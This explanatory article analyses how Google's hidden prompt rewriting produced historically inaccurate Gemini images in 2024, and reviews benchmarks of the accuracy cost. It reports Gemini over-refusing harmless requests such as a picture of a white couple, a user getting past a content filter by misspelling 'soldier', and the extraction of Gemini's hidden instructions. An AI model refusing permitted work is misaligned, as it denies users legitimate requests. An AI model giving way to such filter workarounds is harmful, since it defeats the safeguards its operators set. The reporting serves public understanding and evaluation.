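# Google Gemini's 2024 image generation failure as an unforeseen side effect of tuning

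## What happened to Gemini's image generator in February 2024

Gemini is a chatbot that Google launched in March 2023 as Bard and renamed in February 2024. For about three weeks that month, it could generate pictures of people on request. Some pictures showed Black and Asian people in Nazi German uniforms, or women of colour as nineteenth-century United States senators. Gemini also refused some requests for pictures of white people while fulfilling the same requests for other groups. After the images spread on the social network X, Google switched off Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people on 22 February. The next day, Google blamed its "tuning", the adjustments meant to make the pictures show a range of people.

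The dispute was still going in July 2025, when a US executive order criticised an AI model that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers (Federal Register, 2025). The order did not name the model, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* traced its examples to Gemini and a similar tool from Meta. The Gemini case is a fairly clear example of a side effect, meaning a change in behaviour that an intervention causes but its designers did not intend. Google altered a system to serve a purpose it was willing to state publicly, and its executives disowned the results within days.

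### The parts of the system

A request for a picture went through at least two models. The first was a large language model. NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* describes this as a program that predicts the next word or sequence of words based on an enormous body of text from the internet. Google describes Gemini as an interface to such a model. A prompt is the text that a user or another program gives a model to act on.

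The second was Imagen 2, a text-to-image model, which turns a written description into a picture. *Google Bard adds Imagen 2 image generation* (2024) quotes Eli Collins of Google DeepMind, the company's AI research division, who called it a diffusion-based model and said it was trained on images paired with descriptions. A diffusion model learns from such pairs how to recover a picture from visual noise. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the description.

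Most image prompts leave out details that the picture has to show. "Someone walking a dog", for example, does not specify the walker's age, sex or ethnicity. Without further guidance, the model tends to fill in whatever its training pictures most often associate with the words. According to the Associated Press article *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*, studies have found that unfiltered image generators are more likely to show lighter-skinned men when asked for a person in various contexts.

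Developers can work against this at several points. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples, and it changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. In one common form, human reviewers rank different responses and the developer uses their preferences to train the model, a process that The Dispatch described as essential to making a raw model useful. A hidden instruction is text that the developer supplies out of the user's sight and the model processes along with the user's prompt. It doesn't change the weights. A diversity instruction is a hidden instruction to vary the race, ethnicity or gender of the people depicted. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* reported that Gemini rewrote users' prompts to make the images more diverse. Filters block a request or a finished picture without changing how the model draws.

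On 21 February, Robertson asked Gemini for pictures of the Founding Fathers, the political leaders of the American Revolution, and got group portraits of almost exclusively white men in white wigs (*Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*). Gemini was therefore capable of drawing such men. The problem was what it tended to do when the prompt was worded differently. A stable tendency to act in a certain way in certain conditions is called a disposition, and a system can be capable of something without being disposed to do it. One good picture is enough to establish a capability, but a disposition only becomes visible over many prompts, so it is much easier to miss before a launch.

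### From the launch to the first complaints

Google added free image generation to Bard on 1 February 2024, in English and in most countries. *Bard's latest updates*, Google's announcement, described the precautions the company had taken: a digital watermark in the pixels of each image, limits on violent, offensive and sexually explicit content, and filters against pictures of named people. It did not mention any measure to vary the ethnicity or gender of the people in the pictures, so users who later saw the results had no public account of the aim behind them.

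The complaints seem to have begun with Debarghya Das, a former Google engineer who asked for images of women from various countries and posted screenshots of mostly non-white women (Crimmins, *Why Google's new AI Gemini accused of refusing to acknowledge the existence of white people*). Das also cautioned that results were probabilistic and that Google was probably running experiments constantly. Other users then requested images of the Founding Fathers, Vikings, popes and people born in Scotland in the 1800s. Elon Musk, who owns X and a rival AI company, amplified the posts, as did the psychologist Jordan Peterson. Some accounts presented the images as part of a campaign against white people, but the user who had posted the most notorious pictures, of German soldiers, told followers that portraying diversity was good in certain cases and that Gemini lacked nuance.

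### Four documented outputs

Gemini refused a user's request for an image of a German soldier in 1943. When the user tried again with "soldier" misspelt as "Solidier", Gemini drew several pictures in which people of colour wore German uniforms, The New York Times' *Google stops AI from creating human images after inaccuracies* reported. Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini’s ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity* (2024) said the user had misspelled the word deliberately to get around the content filter, and that the soldiers appeared to be Black, Asian and Indigenous. Robertson could not get the picture on a desktop computer, but a colleague at The Verge could on the mobile app, where the soldiers appeared to be a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. Google had evidently anticipated requests for pictures of Nazis and set up a filter for them, but whatever determined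 the soldiers' appearance did not reflect who had served in that army.

The prompt "generate a picture of a US senator from the 1800s" gave Robertson what appeared to be three women of colour and an Asian American man. Gemini described the senators as "diverse", a word the prompt did not contain. The first woman to serve in the Senate was white and served in 1922. This is the best documented of the four cases because the reporter typed the prompt and published a screenshot of the answer.

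The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) described a screenshot from a popular X account in which Gemini responded to a request for "an image of a pope" with an Indian woman and a Black man. The Post noted that the Catholic Church bars women from the office, but that several of the cardinals then considered contenders for it were Black men from African countries. The prompt also didn't name a century. The pope images are therefore a weaker example of historical error than the images of senators.

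Users tried the prompt "Generate a glamour shot of a couple" with different groups named before "couple". Engadget reported that "Chinese", "Jewish" and "South African" all produced pictures, while "white" produced a refusal that cited "the potential for perpetuating harmful stereotypes and biases". The New York Times reported that Gemini likewise depicted Chinese and Black couples but not white ones. It quoted a refusal stating that Gemini could not depict people by ethnicity or skin tone, although it had done so for the other requests. The pattern did not always hold. When Crimmins asked for a white person and then for a Black person, Gemini declined both requests.

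These reports show that the behaviour was real, but not how common it was. The Associated Press could not independently verify which prompts produced the images of soldiers and founders that drew the most attention. When the Washington Post's reporter tried the tool before the shutdown, it produced white people for "a beautiful woman", "a handsome man", an engineer, a teacher, a social media influencer and a gay couple. Images of the Founding Fathers also varied between users. "A portrait of a Founding Father of America" gave one account a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another darker-skinned man, while Crimmins got several white men and one man of colour. People posted the failures because they were striking, but had no reason to post ordinary pictures. Google may also have been changing the system during those days, since some users reported more accurate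 results as the week went on, according to VentureBeat's *Google Gemini’s wokeness sparks debate over AI censorship*.

### Google's statements

Google first responded on 21 February. Jack Krawczyk, the product lead for Gemini, acknowledged inaccuracies in "some historical image generation depictions". He said Google would keep reflecting its global user base for open-ended prompts, such as a person walking a dog, but that historical contexts had "more nuance to them" and the company would "further tune" for those. Krawczyk called this part of the alignment process, which means making a system behave as people want. In a second statement that day, the company called the wide range of people in Gemini's pictures "generally a good thing" that was "missing the mark here". Google did not address the refusals in either statement.

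The next morning Google announced that it would pause generating images of people and release an improved version soon; *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reproduced the text. On 23 February the company gave its fullest public account, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible for Google's search engine, among other businesses, wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid known traps, such as violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people, and to work well for users all over the world. He added that someone who asks for football players may want to see a range of people, but someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for.

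According to Raghavan, two things had gone wrong. Google had tuned for variety without allowing for "cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious "over time" than Google intended, and refused harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive, a fault now usually called over-refusal. The senators and soldiers are examples of the first problem, and the white couple is an example of the second. Raghavan added that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any particular group.

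Raghavan's explanation is credible but lacks detail. It matches the outputs that reporters documented, and he admits fault, which a company has little reason to do falsely. But he gave no example of a prompt that Gemini wrongly refused, and did not explain whether "over time" meant the months of development or the three weeks in public. He also did not say what "tuned" meant, which could be new weights, a hidden instruction, a filter or some combination of them. NPR wrote "fine-tuned", and the 2025 executive order describes a model "trained" to behave this way, which is a stronger claim than Raghavan made.

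He promised extensive testing before the feature came back, but would not promise that Gemini would stop producing embarrassing or offensive results. Sourojit Ghosh, a University of Washington researcher who studies bias in image generators, told the Associated Press that this disclaimer was disappointing from a company with Google's data and experience.

On Monday 26 February, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at a trade fair in Barcelona that the feature was "well-intended" but that Google had applied it "too bluntly", according to Mobile World Live's *Google AI expert tackles inappropriate images and bad actors*. He expected it back within a couple of weeks, according to Bloomberg's *DeepMind Chief Says Google's Bungled AI Faces Feature Is Returning Soon* (2024), but Google did not restore it until late August. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by as much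 as 4.4 per cent that Monday, cutting its market value by more than $70 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet drops during renewed fears about Google's AI offerings*.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote to staff on the evening of 27 February, and Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (2024) published the note in full. It covered text as well as images, because users had by then found written answers that struck them as absurd, such as one that declined to say whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm. Pichai wrote that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias", which he called completely unacceptable. His remedies were mostly organisational: structural changes, updated product guidelines, stronger evaluations, better launch processes and more red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system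 fail. The last two amounted to a concession that there were problems with the launch as well as the model.

A few days later, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said more bluntly, in a video that Fortune (2024) reported on, that Google had "definitely messed up", and he blamed mostly "not thorough testing". An essay in Time likewise treated the episode as a failure to build for foreseeable uses. NPR's report took the more forgiving view that these tools can produce results that even their engineers cannot always predict before a launch. Google's *Our approach*, which sets out its later principles for the app, includes the sentence "Large language models can be unpredictable."

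If the effect of the tuning was unpredictable, competent testers who knew about the tuning would probably still have missed it in January 2024. If it was predictable, someone could have found it in an afternoon with a short list of historical prompts, including one for a nineteenth-century senator, and Google was at fault for not looking or for not acting on what its tests found.

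## How hidden prompt rewriting put the wrong people in the pictures

Gemini drew women as nineteenth-century senators because Google was trying to correct a real fault, the narrow range of people in generated pictures. Google changed users' prompts before they reached the image model, without showing users the changes. It did this for prompts about historical senators as well as prompts about people walking dogs. Google has confirmed only part of this account. Users extracted another part from Gemini itself, and some details rely on the word of anonymous employees.

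### The skew in Imagen 2

Google later published its measurements of Imagen 2 in *Imagen 3* (2024), the paper on the model that replaced it. A team separate from the developers generated 100 images for each of 140 professions and sorted the faces by perceived age, gender and skin tone. The developers ran their own test with generic prompts that call for a person.

Both tests used the Monk Skin Tone scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk devised. It has ten shades, from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest), and Google grouped them into four bands.

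| Monk Skin Tone band | Imagen 2, 140 professions | Imagen 2, generic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 (lightest) | 71% | 69.2% |
| 4–6 | 24% | 21.9% |
| 7–8 | 5% | 8.1% |
| 9–10 (darkest) | 0% | 0.8% |

In the profession test, 30 per cent of Imagen 2's faces with a clear gender looked feminine. Of these, 94 per cent looked under 35, compared with 64 per cent of the masculine faces. The typical professional it drew was a light-skinned man. Imagen 3 showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

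A model that drew every doctor as a man and every nurse as a woman would look balanced on average if it were tested on equal numbers of doctor and nurse prompts. Google therefore also counted the prompts for which every image fell into a single category. For half of the generic prompts, all of Imagen 2's images showed people of one perceived gender. For 36 per cent they showed a single age group, and for 26 per cent a single band of skin tone.

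Many East Asian or Hispanic people would fall in the lightest skin-tone band, so the 71 per cent figure does not count only white people. Google warns that products built on Imagen 3 may perform differently from the configuration it tested, and the same is presumably true of Imagen 2 in Gemini. A system this skewed toward light skin would be unlikely to produce the senators that Gemini generated, so the tests probably ran without Gemini's prompt-rewriting step.

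Some of the skew comes from the training pictures, and training can enlarge it. Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, cites an experiment in which a model was trained on a set of faces, 57.5 per cent of them white and 42.5 per cent Black. Of the faces the model produced, 65.7 per cent were white.

Filtering the training data can also change the balance of people in the pictures. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that after the company filtered its training images, its models sometimes drew more men and fewer women than models trained on the full set. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that women appeared disproportionately often in the sexual images that the filters removed. The company later loosened its broadest filters, partly to undo this unintended effect.

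### Earlier corrections by the same method

Changing the words that reach an image model is much cheaper than training it again on different pictures, and it takes effect at once.

In July 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique that acted "at the system level" when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, as "firefighter" does. In the company's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. The announcement did not explain how the technique worked, so users guessed. In NBC News' *No quick fix*, one user, Woolf, described a rumour that DALL·E 2 added "male" or "female", or "Black", "Asian" or "Caucasian", to the prompt at random. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) also described the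 technique as a hidden insertion of terms. It reported that the first results were sometimes awkward, but that few people noticed because OpenAI was still small.

OpenAI was more open about the method with DALL·E 3, which it added to ChatGPT in October 2023. GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT, expanded a vague request into a detailed prompt and sent that to the image model. In an early trial the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned the expansion to specify more varied people whenever a prompt was "ungrounded", meaning it lacked specifics. OpenAI did this "tuning" by rewording an instruction, without changing any weights, and Google may use the word in the same sense.

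The system card also reported that early versions suffered from "over-grounding", in which the rewriter added details that the picture did not need. In one prompt about tiny potato kings, it added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens. Four months before Google launched image generation in its chatbot, OpenAI warned that automatic rewriting may change the meaning of a prompt and may not suit what a particular user wants.

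*Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024) compared DALL·E 3's rewritten prompts with the resulting pictures in the spring of 2024. When the prompt was "a group of rich people", the rewriter began its description with "A diverse group", and slightly fewer than half of 20 images showed a visibly mixed group. When the prompt was just "rich people", a typical rewrite didn't mention diversity. "A successful person" produced 20 young white men in business dress, and none of the 20 rewritten prompts mentioned ethnicity, gender or age. A small difference in wording could therefore determine whether a user saw the effect of the rewriter's additions or the image model's own skew.

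Meta's Imagine, an image generator available inside Instagram and Facebook messages, seems to have worked similarly. Ars Technica had noticed signs of an inserted diversity principle when it tested the tool in December 2023. Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024) describes another test on 1 March, a week after Google's shutdown. Imagine did not respond to "pope", but a request for a group of popes produced Black popes. Many of its images of the Founding Fathers showed a mixed group, and "a group of people in American colonial times" produced a group of Asian women. "Professional American football players" produced only women in football uniforms. Raghavan had named football players as an open request, but these images showed no range of gender.

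Adobe's Firefly is harder to explain by its training pictures alone. Platformer reported that Adobe had paid photographers to shoot thousands of photos for it, yet The Decoder's *Firefly follows Google's footsteps in creating AI images that distort historical reality* describes Firefly images of Black soldiers in Nazi Germany and Black Founding Fathers. Adobe's correction also worked a little differently. According to McKay's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*, it matched the people in a picture to the ethnicities common in the user's region unless the prompt specified an ethnicity. Three companies made much the same historical errors at about the same time, which suggests the cause was their shared aim of correcting the skew more than anything specific to Google.

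### Gemini's pipeline, step by step

Google has confirmed the aim and the image model, but Raghavan did not mention prompt rewriting. The closest thing to an acknowledgement is a notice in Platformer for a podcast interview with Hassabis. One of the topics it lists is why Gemini rewrites prompts to show more diversity.

The fullest account of the steps comes from Solana, in *Google's Culture of Fear*, an article for the outlet Pirate Wires. Solana's sources are anonymous employees, and the article is openly hostile to Google's diversity policies, so its judgements of motive need discounting. Its technical description is more useful, because it is specific and other evidence supports it at several points. According to that description, a request went through four steps:

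1. The user asks for a picture in the chat. Gemini recognises the request as one for an image and passes it to a smaller language model whose only job is to rewrite prompts.
2. The rewriting model turns the request into several descriptions. "Show me an auto mechanic" becomes an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls, an African American woman holding a wrench, a Native American mechanic in a hard hat, and so on.
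3. The system checks these descriptions against its safety policy, which covers such things as self-harm, children and images of real people. The image model then draws the pictures.
4. The system checks the finished pictures against the same policy and returns them to the user.

The rewriter adds the new people at step 2. The image model then works from the rewritten description, which doesn't show which words came from the user and which from the rewriter. If the description calls for a Native American woman in the Senate of the 1850s, a good image model draws one.

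The safety checks do not catch the mistake either, because they screen for violence, sexual content and depictions of real people. A picture of a woman at a Senate desk has none of these, so it passes. The misspelt request for a German soldier got past the filter on wording and then apparently went through the usual rewriting.

Solana's sources said that the team had heard warnings before the launch. They also described how Google built the rewriter. Another language model generated synthetic training examples from a diversity "preamble" several pages long, and Google fine-tuned the small model on them using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves a layer's original weights W unchanged, trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, and adds their product, BA, to W. In a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold 65,536 at rank 8. The small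 model learns to write as if it had been given the preamble, without having to process it for every request.

Speed is the most likely reason for such a design. In Peinl's tests on a university's hardware, a large open language model took about 20 seconds to analyse and rewrite a prompt, while drawing four pictures took 14 seconds. Two smaller models did the rewriting in 0.4 and 0.6 seconds. Peinl recommends fine-tuning a small model on a large one's rewrites, which is close to what Solana's sources said Google had done.

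OpenAI had tested something similar before the launch of DALL·E 3. It scored several set-ups on how well their rewrites matched the behaviour it wanted, though the scores are meaningful only relative to each other. A tuned instruction alone scored 64.0. Adding a second rewrite by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older and cheaper model, raised the score to 77.1, slightly above the 75.3 when GPT-4 did the second rewrite. OpenAI launched with the instruction alone to save time and avoid complexity. A small fine-tuned rewriter was therefore a known option by early 2024, which makes Solana's account easier to believe.

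McKay reports that about two weeks before the pause, an AI expert named Peter Gostev posted a prompt on LinkedIn that got Gemini to reveal its hidden instructions for image requests. Gostev observed that the system explicitly added different ethnicities when it modified a prompt. One such instruction, printed in The Dispatch, required the model to "explicitly specify different genders and ethnicities if I forgot to do so" for any picture that includes people. It also required equal representation of all groups and barred the model from revealing the guidelines.

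A chatbot's report of its own instructions is weak evidence by itself, because a language model can make up a plausible answer, but in this case Gemini's outputs support the report. Know Your Meme's *Google Gemini "Diverse" Prompt Injection* (2024) reproduces an exchange in which Alex Kolicich asked for an image of the people who founded Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of silicon chips. Gemini declined to draw them but offered a written description with the "diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned", although Kolicich had mentioned none. The extracted instruction is written in the first person, as if by the user ("if I forgot"), so a model that received it along with the request could easily treat both as the user's words. Gemini's captions also support the report; one introduced a set of pictures as "diverse soldiers from Oliver Cromwell's army". Another user got Gemini to describe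 the system, and Ars Technica judged that description consistent with how hidden instructions generally work.

The extracted text doesn't quite match Solana's account, because it is only a few sentences long, while he describes several pages of guidance that Google had trained into a separate model. Gemini may have attached the short instruction when it passed a request to the rewriter, or Google may have changed the design during the month. The difference matters for repairs, since an engineer can edit an instruction in minutes, while changing a fine-tuned rewriter requires new examples and more training. It matters much less for the pictures, because in both accounts the system added the extra words before Imagen 2 generated an image.

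### The senator prompt in numbers

A small calculation shows how far an even-handed rule can go wrong. Suppose the rewriter treats "a US senator from the 1800s" the same way as the mechanic, picking one of five ethnicities and one of two genders for each of four images, with equal chances and independently of the other images. These numbers are illustrative because Google has not published its lists or weights.

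A white man is then one combination in ten. Each image shows someone else with probability 0.9, so the chance that no white man appears in any of the four is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.6561,

or about 66 per cent. The chance that all four are white men is 0.1 to the fourth power, or one in 10,000. The set that Robertson published had no white people in it at all, and under these assumptions that would happen in 0.8 to the fourth power of cases, about 41 per cent. It would have been an ordinary result.

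The real Senate of the period was almost entirely white and had no women. Two Black men, Hiram Revels and Blanche Bruce, entered it in the 1870s. Even if any Black man counts as historically possible, only two of the ten combinations are acceptable, so the chance that all four images in a set are acceptable is 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625. The same rule never produces an error for a person walking a dog, because all ten combinations are acceptable.

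The result does not depend much on the details. The extracted instruction was to use different ethnicities, so a rewriter might avoid repeating one. If it picks four different ethnicities from the five at random, white is included 80 per cent of the time and assigned to a man in half of those cases, so 60 per cent of sets have no white man. A random draw is a plausible assumption. Pruna AI's *Addressing bias in models*, a vendor's guide for developers, includes code that picks one of six ethnicities with equal probability and inserts it into the prompt. If each person's ethnicity is drawn this way and gender is decided by a coin toss, the figure rises to 71 per cent.

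An equal draw is therefore enough to make white men scarce, even if no instruction excludes them. About two sets in three would contain no white man under a rule that favoured nobody, and people who saw several such sets in a row understandably suspected a ban. The calculation doesn't show that Google's weights were equal. It also doesn't explain the refusals to draw white couples, because a random draw of ethnicities does not produce a refusal.

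The rule evidently did not apply to every request, since the Founding Fathers in Robertson's pictures were almost all white. In DALL·E 3, the words "a group of" seemed to trigger the rewriting. Gemini may have had its own triggers. If so, the share of wrong pictures depended heavily on how people phrased their requests.

### Why the history went unused

The extracted instruction applies if the user "forgot" to give a gender and an ethnicity, which depends on the wording of the prompt. "Someone walking a dog" and "a US senator from the 1800s" both leave these out, so they get the same treatment.

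But users leave race and gender out of those two prompts for different reasons. The dog walker could be of any race or gender. The senator's office and century already imply a white man, so a user wouldn't think to specify it, and a human illustrator would understand without being told. Know Your Meme traces the affair back to a complaint on 9 February, ten days before Das's post, from a Reddit user who asked Gemini for "a blonde-haired, blue-eyed, Scandinavian woman" and got a woman with dyed hair who looked Indian to the user. That request also implied an ethnicity quite strongly without stating it.

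Imagen 2 might well have drawn the senators more accurately without the rewritten prompts. A model that draws light-skinned men for most professions would probably draw them for this one too, and here that would happen to be correct. A rule that removes this skew everywhere therefore makes images less accurate when the skew matches the historical record. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) set out to measure that loss of accuracy.

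Gemini could almost certainly have said when the first woman entered the Senate if asked directly. But a language model's output depends on its instructions, and the rewriter was instructed to write a description with different genders and ethnicities, with no step in the pipeline, as users and employees describe it, to check who had actually served.

In the Fairchild exchange, Gemini described a group of eight people with a mix of ethnicities and a balance of genders. Fairchild did have eight founders, but all were men. No image model was involved, so the error must have arisen in the language stage. Kolicich guessed that Google had fine-tuned the model at the end of its development and that it "forgot elements of reality" as a result. But the correct number suggests that the model still had at least part of the history available and followed the instruction anyway.

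Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical*, offer a compact way to write down why nothing later in the process repairs this. Call the user's prompt u and the hidden instruction s. A language model f combines them into a representation of the text, and an image generator g turns that representation, plus some random noise ε, into the picture x:

x = g( f(u; s), ε )

The generator g receives the output of f and never u by itself, so it cannot correct what f adds or leaves out. In Gemini, the output of f was apparently a rewritten prompt in plain words. In the newer systems that Park and colleagues studied, it is a list of numbers, but the order of operations is the same.

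Their experiments tested eight recent image systems on 1,024 prompts, with ten images for each. The four systems that process prompts with a language model produced more skewed pictures than the four that use older text encoders. The team then removed the default instructions from the language-model systems and gave them neutral prompts such as "A botanist". Without the instructions, the text representation was less strongly associated with one gender or the other, and far fewer gendered terms appeared when the team decoded it back into words. The decoded text matched the people in the finished pictures on demographic attributes 64 per cent of the time. The incomplete match fits Baum and Villasenor's finding that the image model adds a skew of its own. The hidden text steered these systems towards stereotypes and Gemini away from them, in both cases before image generation began.

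A rewriter can take account of history, at least if given enough time. Peinl had four language models spot likely biases in prompts and write more varied versions for open image generators. On prompts about jobs, the rewrites raised the share of non-white people in Stable Diffusion 3.5's images from 25 per cent to between 47 and 57 per cent, depending on the language model. Peinl then tried five prompts from the viral posts about Gemini, and the models mostly handled requests such as "king of England" and "Viking" correctly.

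There were exceptions. Mistral, a French company's model, made three of four kings of England female and also specified a person of colour. ChatGPT specified a female pope, but the image generator drew a Black pope instead, apparently because the rewritten prompt also contained the phrase "blending cultural influences". The experiment used only five historical prompts, too few for a reliable error rate, but it shows that off-the-shelf language models could apply what they had learned about the past while rewriting for diversity, so Gemini's errors were not an unavoidable result of the method.

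Unlike a small, fast rewriter, Peinl's models wrote out an analysis of the prompt before rewriting it, which took most of the 20 seconds. When Peinl tried a small model called Phi-4, it failed to predict which biases a prompt would trigger and kept adding requests for "diverse representation", which makes no sense in a picture of one person. If Google did train a small model on several pages of guidance, the model might not have learned any exceptions for historical subjects, particularly if few of the training examples were historical. This is a guess, because Google has published neither the guidance nor the examples.

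Proposed remedies have the same problem. Park and colleagues propose FairPro, a system that writes a new hidden instruction for each prompt, keeping whatever the user specified and varying only the rest. For "a female data engineer", it varies age and ethnicity but not sex. This approach is close to what Raghavan said Google had wanted, and in their tests it reduced the skew while the pictures matched the prompts almost as well as before. But the user didn't specify the senator's race and sex either, so the rule helps only if the language model infers them from the century.

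Ars Technica suggested that Google could tell the system not to add diversity when a prompt involves a historical subject. That would have fixed the pictures of the senators and the soldiers, but it would also have left every historical prompt to the skewed image model, which might then have drawn colonial America without the Black and Native American people who lived there. It is also unclear whether some prompts, such as "a pope", are historical. A working rule would have to account for who could plausibly have been present in each scene. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work, and guessed that Google had not given its staff the resources to do it in the time they had.

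## What diversity instructions cost in historical accuracy

Diversity instructions tend to make historical pictures less accurate. Yixin Wan and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, measured this loss in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They introduced DoFaiR, a benchmark for demographic factuality, or how well the race and gender of the people in a picture match those of the people who were really there. They could not test Gemini because Google had switched off its ability to generate pictures of people, so they tested DALL-E 3 and an older open model, Stable Diffusion 2.0.

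### How DoFaiR scores a picture

DoFaiR has 756 records, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each record names a historical event, a group that took part, and the races or genders in that group. The team asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, for famous events since 1700 in six parts of the world and for the groups involved. A program then searched Wikipedia for passages about each group, and GPT-4o used those passages to label which races or genders were present and which were in the majority. Two volunteers checked 130 records and judged about 93 per cent of the labels correct.

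For each record, the team asked the image model for the faces of representative members of the group. They then repeated the request with each of two instructions from earlier research. The direct instruction asked for people from diverse racial groups (or genders, in the gender tests). The conditional one asked for the picture "if all individuals can be" members of the group, regardless of race or gender. Neither instruction mentioned history. The FairFace classifier found the faces in each picture and assigned each face to one of seven racial groups and one of two genders.

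The two most useful scores compare the groups in the picture with the groups in the record. For race, they are:

accuracy of involved groups = (groups correctly shown + groups correctly left out) / 7

diversity divergence = (groups shown − groups really present) / 7

If only white people took part in an event and the picture shows white, Black, East Asian and Latino people, the picture has three groups too many. There are seven groups in total, so its divergence is 3/7, or about 0.43. It correctly shows one group and correctly leaves out three, so its accuracy is 4/7, or about 0.57. The team averaged these scores over all the pictures and gave them as percentages.

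If the picture showed only Black people, its divergence would be zero, because it would have the right number of groups, and its accuracy would be 5/7, or about 0.71. A picture showing only the wrong group can therefore score better than one that mixes the right group with others. The scores detect added groups well, but they are too lenient when a picture replaces one group with another, as with Robertson's senators.

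### How much accuracy the models lost

DALL-E 3's accuracy on race fell from 64.9 per cent without a diversity instruction to 56.6 per cent with the direct instruction and 56.4 per cent with the conditional one. Divergence rose from 19.0 per cent to 28.4 and 31.0 per cent respectively. Multiplying the divergence percentages by seven converts them to numbers of racial groups. The average picture had 1.3 groups too many without an instruction, 2.0 with the direct instruction and 2.2 with the conditional one.

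The pictures were thus quite inaccurate even without an added instruction. OpenAI's prompt rewriting may have contributed, if it was active during the tests, and mistakes by the classifier, FairFace, probably did too. *FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared FairFace's labels with those of three human annotators on 100 generated images and found that FairFace was wrong about gender 1.9 per cent of the time and about race 19.6 per cent of the time. At that rate, if the errors are independent, a picture of five people of the same race has about a two in three chance of containing at least one mislabelled face, and the mistake would usually add a group to the count. The same classifier labelled the pictures made with and without an instruction, so the difference between the two results is more reliable than either result alone.

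Stable Diffusion lost less accuracy. Its accuracy on race fell from 63.7 per cent to 60.8 per cent with the conditional instruction and 58.6 per cent with the direct one, while its accuracy on gender fell by at most about one percentage point. The most likely reason is that it follows instructions less closely. When the team later gave it longer prompts, it produced no meaningful images.

More diversity did not always reduce accuracy. When given a diversity instruction, DALL-E 3 produced more racially diverse pictures for 54.7 per cent of the records, and accuracy fell in 63.8 per cent of those cases. In the rest, accuracy stayed the same or improved. This is plausible because the average race record lists 2.3 racial groups. The nineteenth-century Senate is close to the worst case for a diversity instruction because almost all its members were white.

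### Checking the headline figures

According to the paper's summary, the two instructions increased divergence by 181.66 per cent on average and reduced accuracy by 11.03 per cent. Both figures need careful interpretation.

The first is the mean of four percentage changes, all for DALL-E 3:

| Instruction | Divergence before | Divergence after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, direct | 18.98% | 28.44% | +49.8% |
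| Race, conditional | 18.98% | 31.01% | +63.4% |
| Gender, direct | 5.22% | 21.33% | +308.6% |
| Gender, conditional | 5.22% | 21.13% | +304.8% |

The two gender rows dominate the average because their baselines are so low. Divergence rose by about 16 percentage points for gender and by 9 to 12 for race. For race, that is a relative increase of between a half and two-thirds, much smaller than the near tripling in the headline figure.

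One of the gender rows in the revised preprint is also probably a copying error. DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion have the same four scores under the direct instruction (81.12, 71.68, 62.70 and 21.33), and two different models are very unlikely to match to two decimal places on all four. If DALL-E 3's row is the wrong one, the 181.66 per cent figure is wrong too, because it depends on the 21.33.

The accuracy figure does not quite follow from the table either. The same calculation gives relative falls of 12.7 and 13.1 per cent for race and 8.5 and 11.0 per cent for gender, which average 11.35 per cent. The published 11.03 per cent matches the gender result under the conditional instruction alone, so the team may have reported one row as the average. The discrepancy is small, but "11 per cent" is also easy to misread as percentage points, when the average fall was about 8 points. The race results,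 which don't involve the duplicated row, show a fall of slightly more than 8 points.

### Adding the facts to the prompt

Wan and colleagues then looked for ways to keep the diversity instruction without the errors. They first had a language model reason step by step about the request before DALL-E 3 drew the picture. They judged this a failure because nothing directed the reasoning towards the facts. Much as in the Fairchild exchange, the model could work out that only men took part in an event and then plan how to change that.

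The paper's own method, fact-augmented intervention, uses a language model to identify the racial or gender make-up of a historical group before the image model generates anything. In one version, the language model relies on what it learned from its training data. In the other, it summarises passages that a program retrieves from Wikipedia. Both versions add these facts to the image prompt along with the diversity instruction.

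The table shows DALL-E 3's accuracy with each method. The first figure in each cell is for the direct instruction and the second is for the conditional one.

| Method | Race accuracy | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9% | 78.4% |
| Instruction alone | 56.6% / 56.4% | 71.7% / 69.7% |
| Instruction and step-by-step reasoning | 64.8% / 62.9% | 70.0% / 71.8% |
| Instruction and stated facts | 66.1% / 60.9% | 80.2% / 78.1% |
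| Instruction and retrieved facts | 68.6% / 69.5% | 77.5% / 79.3% |

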